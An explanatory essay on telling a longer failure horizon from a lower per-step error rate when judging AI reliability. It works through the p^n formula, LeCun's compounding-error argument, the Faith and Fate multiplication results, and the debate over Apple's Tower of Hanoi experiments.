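# Telling a longer failure horizon from a lower error rate in claims about AI reliability

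## How task length, error rate and failure horizon are related

Large language models now carry out tasks of hundreds or thousands of steps, such as repairing software or gathering an answer from many web pages. They usually fail more often as the tasks get longer. Researchers describe this tendency by the rate at which a model makes mistakes along the way and by the task length at which it starts to fail more often than it succeeds. Both measures tend to improve from one generation of models to the next, and it is easy to mistake a gain in one for a gain in both.

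When a new model finishes a 1,000-step task that its predecessor failed, it may be making fewer errors per step. It may also perform as its predecessor did for the first several hundred steps but break down later. Or its developers may have supplied help, such as a calculator, more room to write, or several attempts with a vote among them. Success on the longer task therefore isn't enough to show a lower error rate. The distinction matters for shorter tasks too, because a lower error rate would make a 100-step task more reliable, while a later breakdown would not.

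### Terms

The *task-length curve* plots the share of tasks a system completes against the length of the tasks. The *failure horizon* is the length at which that share falls to a stated level, which is 50% unless the text names another. Length can be measured in steps or in time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, keeps a running record titled *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which measures length as the time a human expert needs for the task and calls the failure horizon the *time horizon*.

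The *per-step error rate* is the chance that the system gets a given step wrong. This chance may change with the position of the step, what has gone before, or the total length of the task, although people often quote it as a single figure. It also depends on what counts as an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, count a step as correct if the system moved correctly from the previous state to the next one, even if the previous state was wrong. A model that keeps a running total and adds 7 correctly to a wrong subtotal has made no new error by this measure, though its task has already failed. Their figure for whole tasks counts only runs with no mistakes up to the step in question.

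The *hazard* is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. It differs from the per-step error rate in two ways. It excludes mistakes made after a run has already failed, and it counts only failures of the task, not errors that the system notices and repairs in time. Such a repair is called a *recovery*. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes errors from failures, defining an error as a deviation in the state of a run and a failure as a violation of what the task required.

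A *scaffold* is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory, checks or repeated attempts. Wang and colleagues call it a "harness". Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, treats the model and its scaffold together as the agent, which makes sense here because the result on a long task depends on both.

### From an error rate to a horizon

Suppose that a task consists of n steps and that the system gets each one right with probability p. If success at one step has no bearing on the next, the chance of two correct steps in a row is p × p, the chance of three is p × p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is

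S(n) = pⁿ

Engineers use the same product for a machine that stops when any one of its parts fails. To find the horizon at a success level s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln(p) = ln(s), and so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

This is Proposition 1 of Sinha and colleagues, who round H up to a whole step. The 50% horizon is 69 steps for a system that gets 99% of its steps right, 693 steps at 99.9%, and about 6,930 at 99.99%.

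When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A small gain in accuracy therefore lengthens the horizon more when accuracy is already high. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.1% lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 77, while raising it from 99.8% to 99.9% doubles the horizon from 347 steps to 693. Sinha and colleagues infer that short tests can make progress seem to be slowing while horizons are still lengthening fast. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses the same relation to explain why horizons have grown exponentially. A model's error typically falls as a power law in the amount of computation used to train it. If that amount grows exponentially over time, the error falls exponentially, and the horizon, which is roughly proportional to the inverse of the error, grows exponentially.

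The formula also fixes the ratios between horizons at different success levels. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(p) and the 50% horizon is ln(0.5)/ln(p). Dividing the first by the second cancels p and leaves ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, so the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon whatever the error rate. The same arithmetic, set out by Ord (2025) in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, makes the 90% horizon about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

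Ord compares a system of this kind to a radioactive atom, and its 50% horizon to a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a system with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. The chance of failing at the next step doesn't depend on how many steps the system has already completed. After 600 steps without an error, a system with a horizon of 693 steps still has a 50% chance of completing another 693. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord has since withdrawn the suggestion that real agents behave this way. The model is still useful for the other purpose he proposed, as a baseline for measuring how far real agents depart from it.

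### What the formula assumes

The formula pⁿ is based on the assumptions that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors at different steps are independent, and that the system never recovers, so a single error makes the whole task fail. Sinha and colleagues state these assumptions and say that real models do not meet them.

Take constancy first. Wang and colleagues give the general form, which holds for any failure from which there is no return:

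S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

Here h₁ is the hazard at the first step, h₂ the hazard at the second, and so on. The simple formula is the special case in which all the hazards are equal. A success rate at one length does not determine the hazards, because very different sets of factors can multiply to the same product. A whole task-length curve may not determine them either. Zhao shows that the same curve can come from hazards that rise, stay level or fall within each task, if the tasks also differ in difficulty. Sinha and colleagues scored every step of long runs and found that accuracy at single steps fell as the runs went on.

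The assumption that errors are independent also fails. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of how models lose track of a changing state while they reason, reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. If the first error fails the task, later errors can't affect the horizon, so only the 3.1% rate matters. If the two rates held at every position, about 3.3% of all steps would be wrong. The formula would turn this average into a 50% horizon of about 21 steps, when the true figure would be about 22. This gap is small, but it would widen if errors clustered more strongly, because more of the errors behind the average would come from runs that had already failed.

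When a task can survive a first mistake, recovery can matter more than the error rate. Wang and colleagues show this with a small model that uses illustrative numbers. A run is either clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently and some chance of becoming clean again. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if contaminated runs never recover, compared with about 60% if they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

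The same model gives a 50% horizon of 44 steps without recovery and roughly 150 steps with it, although errors arise in a clean run at the same rate in both cases. Someone who knew only that 60% of runs survive 100 steps and applied pⁿ would estimate the error rate at 0.5% per step, which is one-sixth of the true rate for a clean run.

### Two systems with the same horizon

Suppose system X gets 0.1% of its steps wrong at every task length and all the assumptions of the simple formula hold, so its hazard is 0.001 at every step. System Y has zero hazard for the first 692 steps and always fails at step 693. Both have a 50% horizon of 693 steps, but on 100-step tasks X succeeds 90% of the time and Y always succeeds. Y is an extreme case of an *accuracy cliff*, where success falls more steeply with task length than it would under a constant, independent per-step error rate.

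If both horizons double to 1,386 steps, X must have halved its error rate to 0.05%, which raises its success rate at 100 steps from 90% to 95%. Y only has to fail at step 1,386 instead of step 693, so its success rate at 100 steps stays the same.

| System | 50% horizon | Success at 100 steps | At 500 steps | At 1,000 steps | At 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, before | 693 | 90% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
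| X, after | 1,386 | 95% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| Y, before | 693 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Y, after | 1,386 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Someone who tested only at 1,000 steps would see X's success rate rise from 37% to 61% and Y's rise from 0% to 100%. Y shows the larger gain even though its first 692 steps are unchanged.

Converting between a failure horizon and an error rate gives wrong results for Y in both directions. The formula turns Y's horizon of 693 steps into an error rate of 0.1%, which implies about ten failures in every hundred 100-step tasks, but Y has none. In the other direction, a tester who runs Y only on short tasks counts no errors, and the formula turns that into an infinite horizon. Counting errors over whole runs does not help much. X fails on average once in 1,000 steps and Y once in 693, which are figures of the same order, and the count omits where in the run the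 failures occur, which is what distinguishes the two systems. Converting a horizon into an error rate, or the reverse, requires stated assumptions, and whoever makes the conversion has to give evidence for them.

Measuring the horizon at a second success level is a partial check. X has an 80% horizon of about 223 steps, the expected 0.32 of its 50% horizon, while Y's two horizons are equal, a ratio of 1. In real measurements, the ratio can also fall below 0.32. The AI agents in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, a ratio of about 0.17 to 0.25.

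### What can move a horizon

A lower error rate lengthens the horizon, as it does for X, and so does a hazard that grows more slowly. For example, a system's hazard might start near zero and rise in proportion to the steps already taken, reaching 0.2% at step 693. Its 50% horizon is then 693 steps, and it succeeds on 98.6% of 100-step tasks. If the hazard rises a quarter as fast, the horizon doubles and success at 100 steps increases to 99.6%. The gain on short tasks is small because the system already completed nearly all of them.

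Recovery lengthens the horizon without reducing the number of new errors, and outside help can do the same. If a scaffold has a model with a 1% error rate attempt each step three times and takes the majority answer, that answer is wrong on about 0.03% of steps, provided the model's errors are independent across attempts. The horizon rises from 69 steps to more than 2,300, although the model still errs on 1% of its attempts. Independence is a strong assumption because, as Wang and colleagues note, copies of one model tend to share their errors.

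A higher cap on output is another cause, and the one most likely to produce something like system Y. Language models write in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and testers or providers cap how many a model may write. A model that writes ten tokens per step with a cap of 6,920 can finish at most 692 steps, however accurate it is, and doubling the cap doubles that horizon.

Finally, the horizon changes when the definition of a step changes. If testers count ten of X's steps as one, its error rate becomes 1% and its horizon 70, although X does exactly what it did before. Steps are even harder to count when an agent acts in an open environment. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to use a company's chat system to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some software. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else,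 and waited for 81 turns. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the agent made only two changes to anything outside itself. They also point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so the length of a run depends partly on the errors in it.

Measuring task length in human time avoids that circularity, but people still have to choose the tasks and estimate the times. When METR (2026) revised its test suite, it added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition, the human time estimate, or both for another 53. The same model can therefore have different horizons on the two versions.

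## LeCun's argument that errors compound, and whether long correct outputs refute it

The best-known use of the formula pⁿ is as an argument against language models themselves. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made it on Twitter on 26 March 2023, declaring that autoregressive LLMs are doomed. A model is *autoregressive* if it writes one token at a time and chooses each token on the basis of those before it, as nearly all large language models do. Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese page of notes, reproduces his thread. LeCun defined e as "the probability that any generated token exits the tree of 'correct' answers" and concluded that an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

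P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

This is pⁿ with tokens as the steps. If e is 1%, only about 4 in 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens are correct. LeCun granted that training can make e smaller but wrote that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He thought a solution would require models that write fluently without being autoregressive.

LeCun kept the argument in his lectures. His slides for the University of Washington added that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)" (LeCun, 2024), and he used the same text at Harvard two months later (LeCun, 2024). According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slide at New York University in September 2025 added the words "assuming independence of errors". He had already called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are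 Independent?*. He was still arguing for a different approach in April 2026, when he gave a lecture proposing systems that predict the results of an action and use the prediction to plan (Brown University, 2026).

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: a model can't recover from an error, errors are independent, and the chance of an error is the same at every token.

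### Whether every error is fatal

LeCun's tree contains every text a model could write, with a branch for each possible next token. A model leaves the correct part of the tree when it writes a token after which no continuation would make a correct answer. Suppose it writes "7 × 8 = 54", adds "no, 56", and goes on to the right total. If a correct answer only needs the right total, the model never left the correct part, but if a correct answer can't contain a false statement, it left at "54". By either definition, a model that leaves the correct part can't return. When only the total matters, though, a model can write a wrong token without leaving, so e is the hazard of leaving, which is lower than the share of tokens that are wrong.

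Models repair some of their mistakes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes mid-text self-correction as routine. But a model's mistakes stay in its context, and it may build on them, for example by wrongly recording a chess piece as captured and then planning around the loss. Text that follows such a mistake may be unlike anything in the training data. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* replies that unfamiliar text can still be coherent and true.

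The study that LeCun cites on his 2024 slides includes a formula for the effect of recovery. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, consider a task that applies the same operation over and over. Let sₙ be the chance that the result is right after n operations, ε the chance of an error when the previous result was right, and c the highest chance of getting back to the right result from a wrong one. Then

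sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

If c is zero, the chance of success shrinks towards zero. Otherwise its upper limit settles at c/(c + ε). With an error rate ε of 1%, that limit is about 1% if c is 0.01%, 50% if c is 1%, and 90% if c is 9%. Dziri and colleagues expect c to be far smaller than ε in their tasks, because they treat recovery as an accident in which a wrong input happens to produce the right output.

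A model that checks its work can also recover from errors. Miranda proposes fitting a two-state model of this kind to the results of language models paired with a verifier, such as a program that checks proofs, and comparing the fit with (1 − e)ⁿ. The proposal is sensible, but the post has no measurements. Success also levels off only if recovery is possible from every error. Otherwise, recovery only lengthens the horizon, as in the small model by Wang and colleagues.

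### Whether errors have to be independent

Dependence between errors can make long answers more likely to succeed. Suppose 1% of all tokens are wrong in a set of 1,000-token answers. If the errors are independent, almost every answer contains at least one. If one answer in ten has 100 wrong tokens and the other nine have none, the error rate is the same but 90% of the answers are flawless. Dependence can also make long answers less likely to succeed. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a faster-than-exponential fall in success with a model in which errors at different positions are linked.

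LeCun's conclusion doesn't require errors to be independent, though. By the general formula in the previous section, if the hazard is at least e at every token, the chance that an n-token answer is correct is at most (1 − e)ⁿ. Rejecting independence therefore changes the predicted probability but not this exponential limit, unless there is also a reason for the hazard to fall towards zero.

### Whether every token carries the same risk

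Arbuzov and colleagues offer such a reason. They divide an answer of n tokens into k *key tokens*, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and n − k others that grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. With a separate error rate for each group, the formula becomes

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They take the share of key tokens to be 5% to 10%. Their main evidence is a study that found that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend measurably on distant context. A model's performance on other tasks correlated closely with how well it predicted those tokens, and almost not at all with how well it predicted the other 91%.

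How k grows with the length of the text matters most. The table gives the chance of a correct answer if each key token has a 1% error rate and the other tokens have none.

| Number of key tokens | 100-token answer | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 37% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 9% of tokens | 91% | 0.01% | about 0 |
| Square root of the length | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
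| Natural logarithm of the length | 95% | 91% | 87% |

A fixed 9% share still gives an exponential decline. It lengthens the half-life from 69 tokens to about 770, but a lower error rate would give the same kind of gain. The decline is slower than exponential only if k grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues present as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Dependence on distant context is also an imperfect guide to which errors are fatal. A missing bracket can break a program even if the model needed only the last few words to place it correctly.

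The risk of error at ordinary tokens has to keep falling too. If it stayed at 0.01%, the half-life would be about 6,900 tokens even if the model never got a key token wrong. The success rate levels off above zero only if the risk per token falls fast enough. For example, if the risk were 1% at the first token, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth at the third and so on, about 98% of answers would stay correct at any length. If it were 1% divided by the token's position, the success rate would still be about 87% after a million tokens, but it would keep falling towards zero.

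Critics can also accept LeCun's formula in full and reply that small gains in accuracy can greatly extend the horizon, since halving the error rate doubles it. At an error rate of 0.001% per token, the half-life is about 69,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. LeCun conceded that training lowers e. His argument matters in practice only if e has a floor high enough to affect the tasks people want done, and the formula doesn't establish one.

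### Errors per token and errors per step

LeCun's e is an error rate per token, while most tests of long tasks count steps. If a step takes t tokens and any wrong token spoils it, the step fails with probability 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ. With an error rate of 0.1% per token, a step of 100 tokens fails 9.5% of the time. If only ten of those tokens can spoil the step, it fails 1% of the time. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how long the steps are and which tokens can spoil them.

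The per-token error rate, e, also depends on how much work the model has to do per token. In the multiplication tests by Dziri and colleagues, a training example with only a question and answer took about 20 tokens, and one that included the working took about 250. If e were a fixed property of the model, writing more would make the final answer less reliable. Yet GPT-4 got more problems right at most sizes when the examples in its prompt included the working, although its accuracy still fell to zero as the problems grew. Each token of the working requires a smaller step than a digit of an answer produced in one go, which would explain a lower error rate per token. A long output can therefore be more reliable than a short one for the same task.

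### Multiplication in 2023

Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models between January and May 2023 on multiplication, logic puzzles, and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They represented each task as a graph in which every node is an intermediate result. Asked to multiply two three-digit numbers without examples, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on the largest problems. These results are for early models and are weak evidence of how well current ones multiply.

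They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had seen but did badly at larger ones, even when it was trained on written-out working. This seems more like a method that works only on familiar problems than a constant error rate compounding. The calculations in correct answers had also appeared more often in the training data than those in wrong answers, which supports this interpretation.

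Dziri and colleagues used the written-out working to separate new errors from inherited ones. A node had a *local error* if its inputs were right but the model calculated the wrong result, and a *propagation error* if the calculation was right but an input was wrong. Propagation errors were usually more common, so many wrong values came from a smaller number of mistakes. But even in this study, which LeCun cites, an error in the working did not always make the final answer wrong. For problems with one four-digit and one two-digit number, a size absent from the training examples, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in the working. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some of the answers.

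### Whether one error rate fits the multiplication results

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) return to these results in an appendix to *The Architecture of Errors*. They give GPT-4's accuracy as 59% at three digits and 4% at four, and claim that no single error rate per node can produce both figures. The paper is a preprint by largely the same group that wrote *Beyond Exponential Decay*, and names no journal or conference, so it appears not to have been peer reviewed.

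The arithmetic supports them. If every operation has the same independent chance of error, accuracy is (1 − ε) raised to the number of operations, N. The ratio between the two values of N must then be

N₄ / N₃ = ln(0.04) / ln(0.59) ≈ 6.1

Long multiplication takes 9 single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and 16 for two four-digit numbers, only 1.8 times as many. Carries and additions grow at about the same pace, so including them barely changes the ratio. The number of operations would have to rise with roughly the sixth power of the number of digits to grow by a factor of 6.1.

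If we count only the digit products, 59% accuracy at three digits implies an error rate of 5.7% per product. At that rate, accuracy at four digits would be 39%, but it was 4%. Working backwards from 4% gives an error rate of 18% per product, which would mean 16% accuracy at three digits. Dziri and colleagues used 500 test examples per task. If they used that many at each size, the sampling error would be about two percentage points, far too small to explain the gap.

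The results therefore don't fit LeCun's formula, because accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate predicts. Arbuzov and colleagues consider the drop consistent with their view that failures come from a limited set of recurring types, but two data points can't establish that. The error rate per operation may have risen with the size of the numbers, or four-digit problems may have been rarer in the training data. GPT-4 may also have guessed at the answer without carrying out all the operations. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes another mechanism for long arithmetic tasks, in which small inaccuracies build up inside the model until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Its two-parameter formula closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on a variety of tasks, with some exceptions.

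Arbuzov and colleagues make a stronger point when they note that accuracy in *Faith and Fate* fell with the amount of calculation, which isn't the same as the number of tokens. They also concede that almost every node in a multiplication is a hard decision, so their own account doesn't solve the problem of compounding errors there. In another appendix, they acknowledge that errors at ordinary tokens can bring back the exponential problem.

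### What a long correct output refutes

A long correct answer is strong evidence against a high error rate. If e were 1% and every error were fatal, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens would be practically impossible. If e were above 0.03%, a model would produce one less than 5% of the time, so success on a single attempt makes a higher rate unlikely. The inference fails if someone picked the success out of many attempts. If e were 0.05%, about one attempt in 150 would still produce a correct answer of that length.

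None of this contradicts the exponential formula, which allows correct outputs of any length if e is small enough. For example, a constant error rate of 1.75% per operation gives 10% accuracy on problems with 130 operations. Arbuzov and colleagues overlook this when they cite DeepSeek-R1's accuracy of at least 10% on such problems, which they think no reasonable constant error rate could produce. Rejecting a constant rate requires measuring accuracy at two or more lengths, as in the multiplication results.

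A correct answer also doesn't by itself show that models recover from errors, because the model may not have made any. To refute the claim that every error is fatal, someone has to find an error in the working of an answer that still came out right. The 82.3% figure is evidence of that kind, though reaching the right answer through memorisation is less useful than noticing and fixing the error.

The limit in LeCun's argument still holds. If the hazard never drops below some fixed value above zero, every success level has a finite horizon, however many long answers a model has already got right. That horizon may be far longer than any task of practical interest. The limit also applies to anything that works step by step, including a person doing long multiplication, and Dziri and colleagues note that their results hold for any method of estimating the steps. The formula therefore gives no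 reason to single out autoregressive models. The kind of system LeCun prefers would do better on long tasks only if it made fewer uncorrected errors, and the same is true of a language model with a verifier.

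## Apple's Tower of Hanoi result and the rebuttals to it

The multiplication results in the last section covered only two sizes of problem. In June 2025, Apple researchers published a larger set of measurements in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They lengthened four puzzles step by step until accuracy fell to nearly zero, and concluded that models trained to reason at length before answering run into a fundamental limit. Critics replied the same month that the tests required answers too long to write, included puzzles with no solution, and barred the models from writing programs.

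Most of the dispute concerns the Tower of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. The moves are easy for anyone who knows the method. The smallest disk moves on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between there is only one legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place.

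### What the Apple experiments found

The other three puzzles were Checker Jumping, where two rows of checkers swap sides along a line; River Crossing, where pairs of people cross in a small boat; and Blocks World, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks. Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with their non-reasoning counterparts. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. They took 25 samples per model at each size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator replayed each list of moves and counted it as correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed.

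Claude with extended thinking was almost perfect at five disks, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven and eight disks, or 127 and 255 moves. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles but collapsed at nine. The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on easy puzzles and fell behind on harder ones, and both kinds failed on the hardest.

The simulator also recorded the first wrong move in each failed solution. With ten disks, the first error typically came around move 100 of 1,023, and with eight disks, around move 40 or 50 of 255. Its position didn't change smoothly with the number of disks. Claude with extended thinking got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

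Two other findings seemed to support the idea of a fundamental limit. The reasoning models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point of collapse, even though most runs were far below the cap. The decline was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy didn't improve, and the collapse came at about the same number of disks.

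### How the disk axis turns an error rate into a collapse

A graph of accuracy against the number of disks exaggerates how suddenly a system fails, because the number of moves grows exponentially with each added disk. By the formula pⁿ, a system with a constant, independent error rate of 0.3% per move solves 68% of seven-disk puzzles but only 5% of ten-disk puzzles.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 0.3% error per move | Success at 0.03% error per move |
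|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 91% | 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 83% | 98% |
| 7 | 127 | 68% | 96% |
| 8 | 255 | 46% | 93% |
| 9 | 511 | 22% | 86% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5% | 74% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 0.2% | 54% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 29% |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 0 | 9% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the success rate, so 68% becomes 46%, then 22%, then 5%. Between seven disks and ten, the only change is that the system has to make more moves. Plotted against the number of moves, the success rate follows an ordinary exponential decline.

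The disk axis also makes improvements look smaller than they are. The 50% horizon is 231 moves (7.9 disks) at an error rate of 0.3% and about 2,310 moves (11.2 disks) at 0.03%. A tenfold cut in the error rate therefore moves the drop by only 3.3 disks, the base-2 logarithm of 10. Halving the error rate moves it by one disk, which someone who looked only at the graph might mistake for a slight improvement.

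*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) criticises the Apple study for leaving out this baseline. It calculates that a model that gets 99.99% of its moves right would still solve only 44% of 13-disk puzzles. This is correct, and it means that a collapse on this graph isn't evidence of a change in how the model works. The calculation doesn't show that the error rate was constant, which would have to be checked against the shape of the drop.

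### Whether the error rate was constant

With a constant error rate, the success rate falls from 90% to 10% over about 4.5 added disks, whatever the error rate is. A faster fall would be an accuracy cliff in the sense defined earlier.

R1's reported results are compatible with a constant error rate per move. Its 18.2% success rate at eight disks implies an error rate of 0.67%, which predicts 3% success at nine disks. A sample of 25 would then contain no successes about 43% of the time. The same error rate predicts 81% success at five disks and 43% at seven, so those sizes would be a better test, but Shojaee and colleagues plotted the results without listing the values.

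Claude's results are harder to reconcile with a constant error rate per move. If "near-perfect" accuracy at five disks means 95%, a constant rate predicts 66% at eight. Even 90% at five disks would predict 42% at eight, yet Shojaee and colleagues describe accuracy as completely collapsed at eight disks and above.

The first wrong moves also suggest that the chance of a mistake on a given move was higher in larger puzzles, even near the start. A per-move error rate low enough for 95% success at five disks would let half of all runs get through about 420 moves without a mistake, but at twelve disks Claude typically went wrong before move 50. The model may have found a taller stack harder to keep track of, or it may have checked its moves less because it wrote out less of its working.

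One weakness of this evidence is that the simulator checks for illegal moves, and a legal move can still be a mistake. For example, a solution that starts by moving the smallest disk to the wrong peg can be legal throughout and still leave the tower on the wrong peg. The first illegal move may therefore come well after the first mistake.

Shojaee and colleagues added a test after critics suggested that random token choice caused the failures. They ran R1 at a temperature of zero, where a model always outputs the most probable token. R1 collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. The test makes random choice an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out compounding errors, since a model can make the same mistakes every time. Repeated runs of one puzzle at a temperature of zero should give the same answer, so the success rate at each size is either 0% or 100% and the curve has to fall in a single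 step.

Raju and Netrapalli used a better design for separating length from size. They kept the puzzle at ten disks and asked for only the first c moves, so they could increase c without adding disks. They numbered the disks in random order to stop the models reciting a memorised solution, and supplied a rule for calculating directly from the turn number which disk to move. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 still collapsed at large c.

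Across the tasks they tested, they report that a constant, independent error rate fits poorly. In their own threshold formula, one of the two parameters counts the likely directions of error. If it is set to 2, the formula becomes

P(correct) = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where r reflects the level of noise. With the same 50% horizon of 231 moves as in the table, this predicts nearly 100% success at six disks' worth of moves, 90% at seven, 43% at eight and 13% at nine. The drop from 90% to 10% takes about 2.2 disks, half as many as with a constant rate.

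Raju and Netrapalli take the good fit as evidence that accuracy drops because small random errors accumulate, not because the models' reasoning fails. The fit does show that accuracy can drop steeply even if a model's method stays the same. But errors that depend only on how far a run has got can't explain why Claude went wrong earlier with twelve disks than with ten. The error rate has to depend on the size of the whole puzzle.

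### Whether the models ran out of room

The most widely repeated rebuttal was that the models did not have enough space to write the answer. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates ten tokens per move. At that rate, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, which is above the cap of 64,000. Khan and colleagues assume eight tokens per move and also find that the answer no longer fits at 13 disks.

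An output cap changes the failure horizon but not the error rate. The cap in this test guarantees failure at 13 disks and above, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those sizes from their results. But the cap can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the answer takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the tokens allowed. The reported failures start at least four disks below the 13-disk limit, although Khan and colleagues claim that the two match. They add that the working takes up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, but a 12-disk answer would still fit.

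In the first version of his comment, Lawsen assumed that models had to rewrite the growing list of moves at every step. This repetition would have exhausted the cap at about seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Readers objected that models don't do this, and in the corrected version Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the cap. Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, later described the comment as a joke filled with errors, according to The Decoder.

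The corrected version argues instead that models choose to stop early. Lawsen cites a Twitter user's replication in which a model wrote that the pattern continues but that it would stop there to keep the answer short. If this is common, the failure horizon would depend on the expected length of the answer and have little to do with errors on individual moves.

A later study, *Lost in Context* (2026), offers some support. It tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, all within the models' output limits, and attributed failures either to a lack of capability or to "context anxiety", a tendency to cut work short as if space were running out. It attributes 73.4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66.3% of R1's to context anxiety, but only 10.7% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

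The two models with the highest shares are the two that Apple studied most closely, so Lawsen's revised argument may be partly right about them. But the percentages depend on how the study classified failures, and they don't show that a model would have succeeded if it had continued. Stopping early produces a list of legal moves that is too short, so it would explain an illegal move at position 50 only if the model had skipped some moves to save space.

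Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long. Each request started from the position the last one had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. It also wrote fewer tokens per request once the puzzles became too large for it, which is hard to explain as a way of avoiding a long answer.

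This is good evidence against output limits as the whole explanation. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also conclude that the difficulty lies in the puzzle's structure, which doesn't follow. When an eight-disk puzzle is split into short requests, the model still has to get 255 moves right, so compounding errors would still make it fail. They also compared Gemini's results with Apple's results for Claude and R1, which they estimated from the published graphs. A comparison with Gemini solving the whole puzzle in one go would have shown whether the split helped.

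In a second experiment, two copies of the model took turns. They did worse, and had trouble from four disks onwards. In most trials, they kept making legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. An error rate based on illegal moves would have been close to zero in those runs.

### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

In Apple's version of River Crossing, each of N actors has an agent, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is present. The boat holds k people. According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, the puzzle can be solved exactly when k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. With a boat that holds three, it is therefore impossible for six or more pairs.

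Shojaee and colleagues had used a three-seat boat for those sizes. As Lawsen pointed out, they scored models as failing puzzles that had no solution, and a model that correctly said so would have received no credit. Because the mistake is in the task, the scores at six pairs and above contain no information about either an error rate or a horizon. The revised paper drops those scores, on the grounds that a larger boat would change the structure of the problem.

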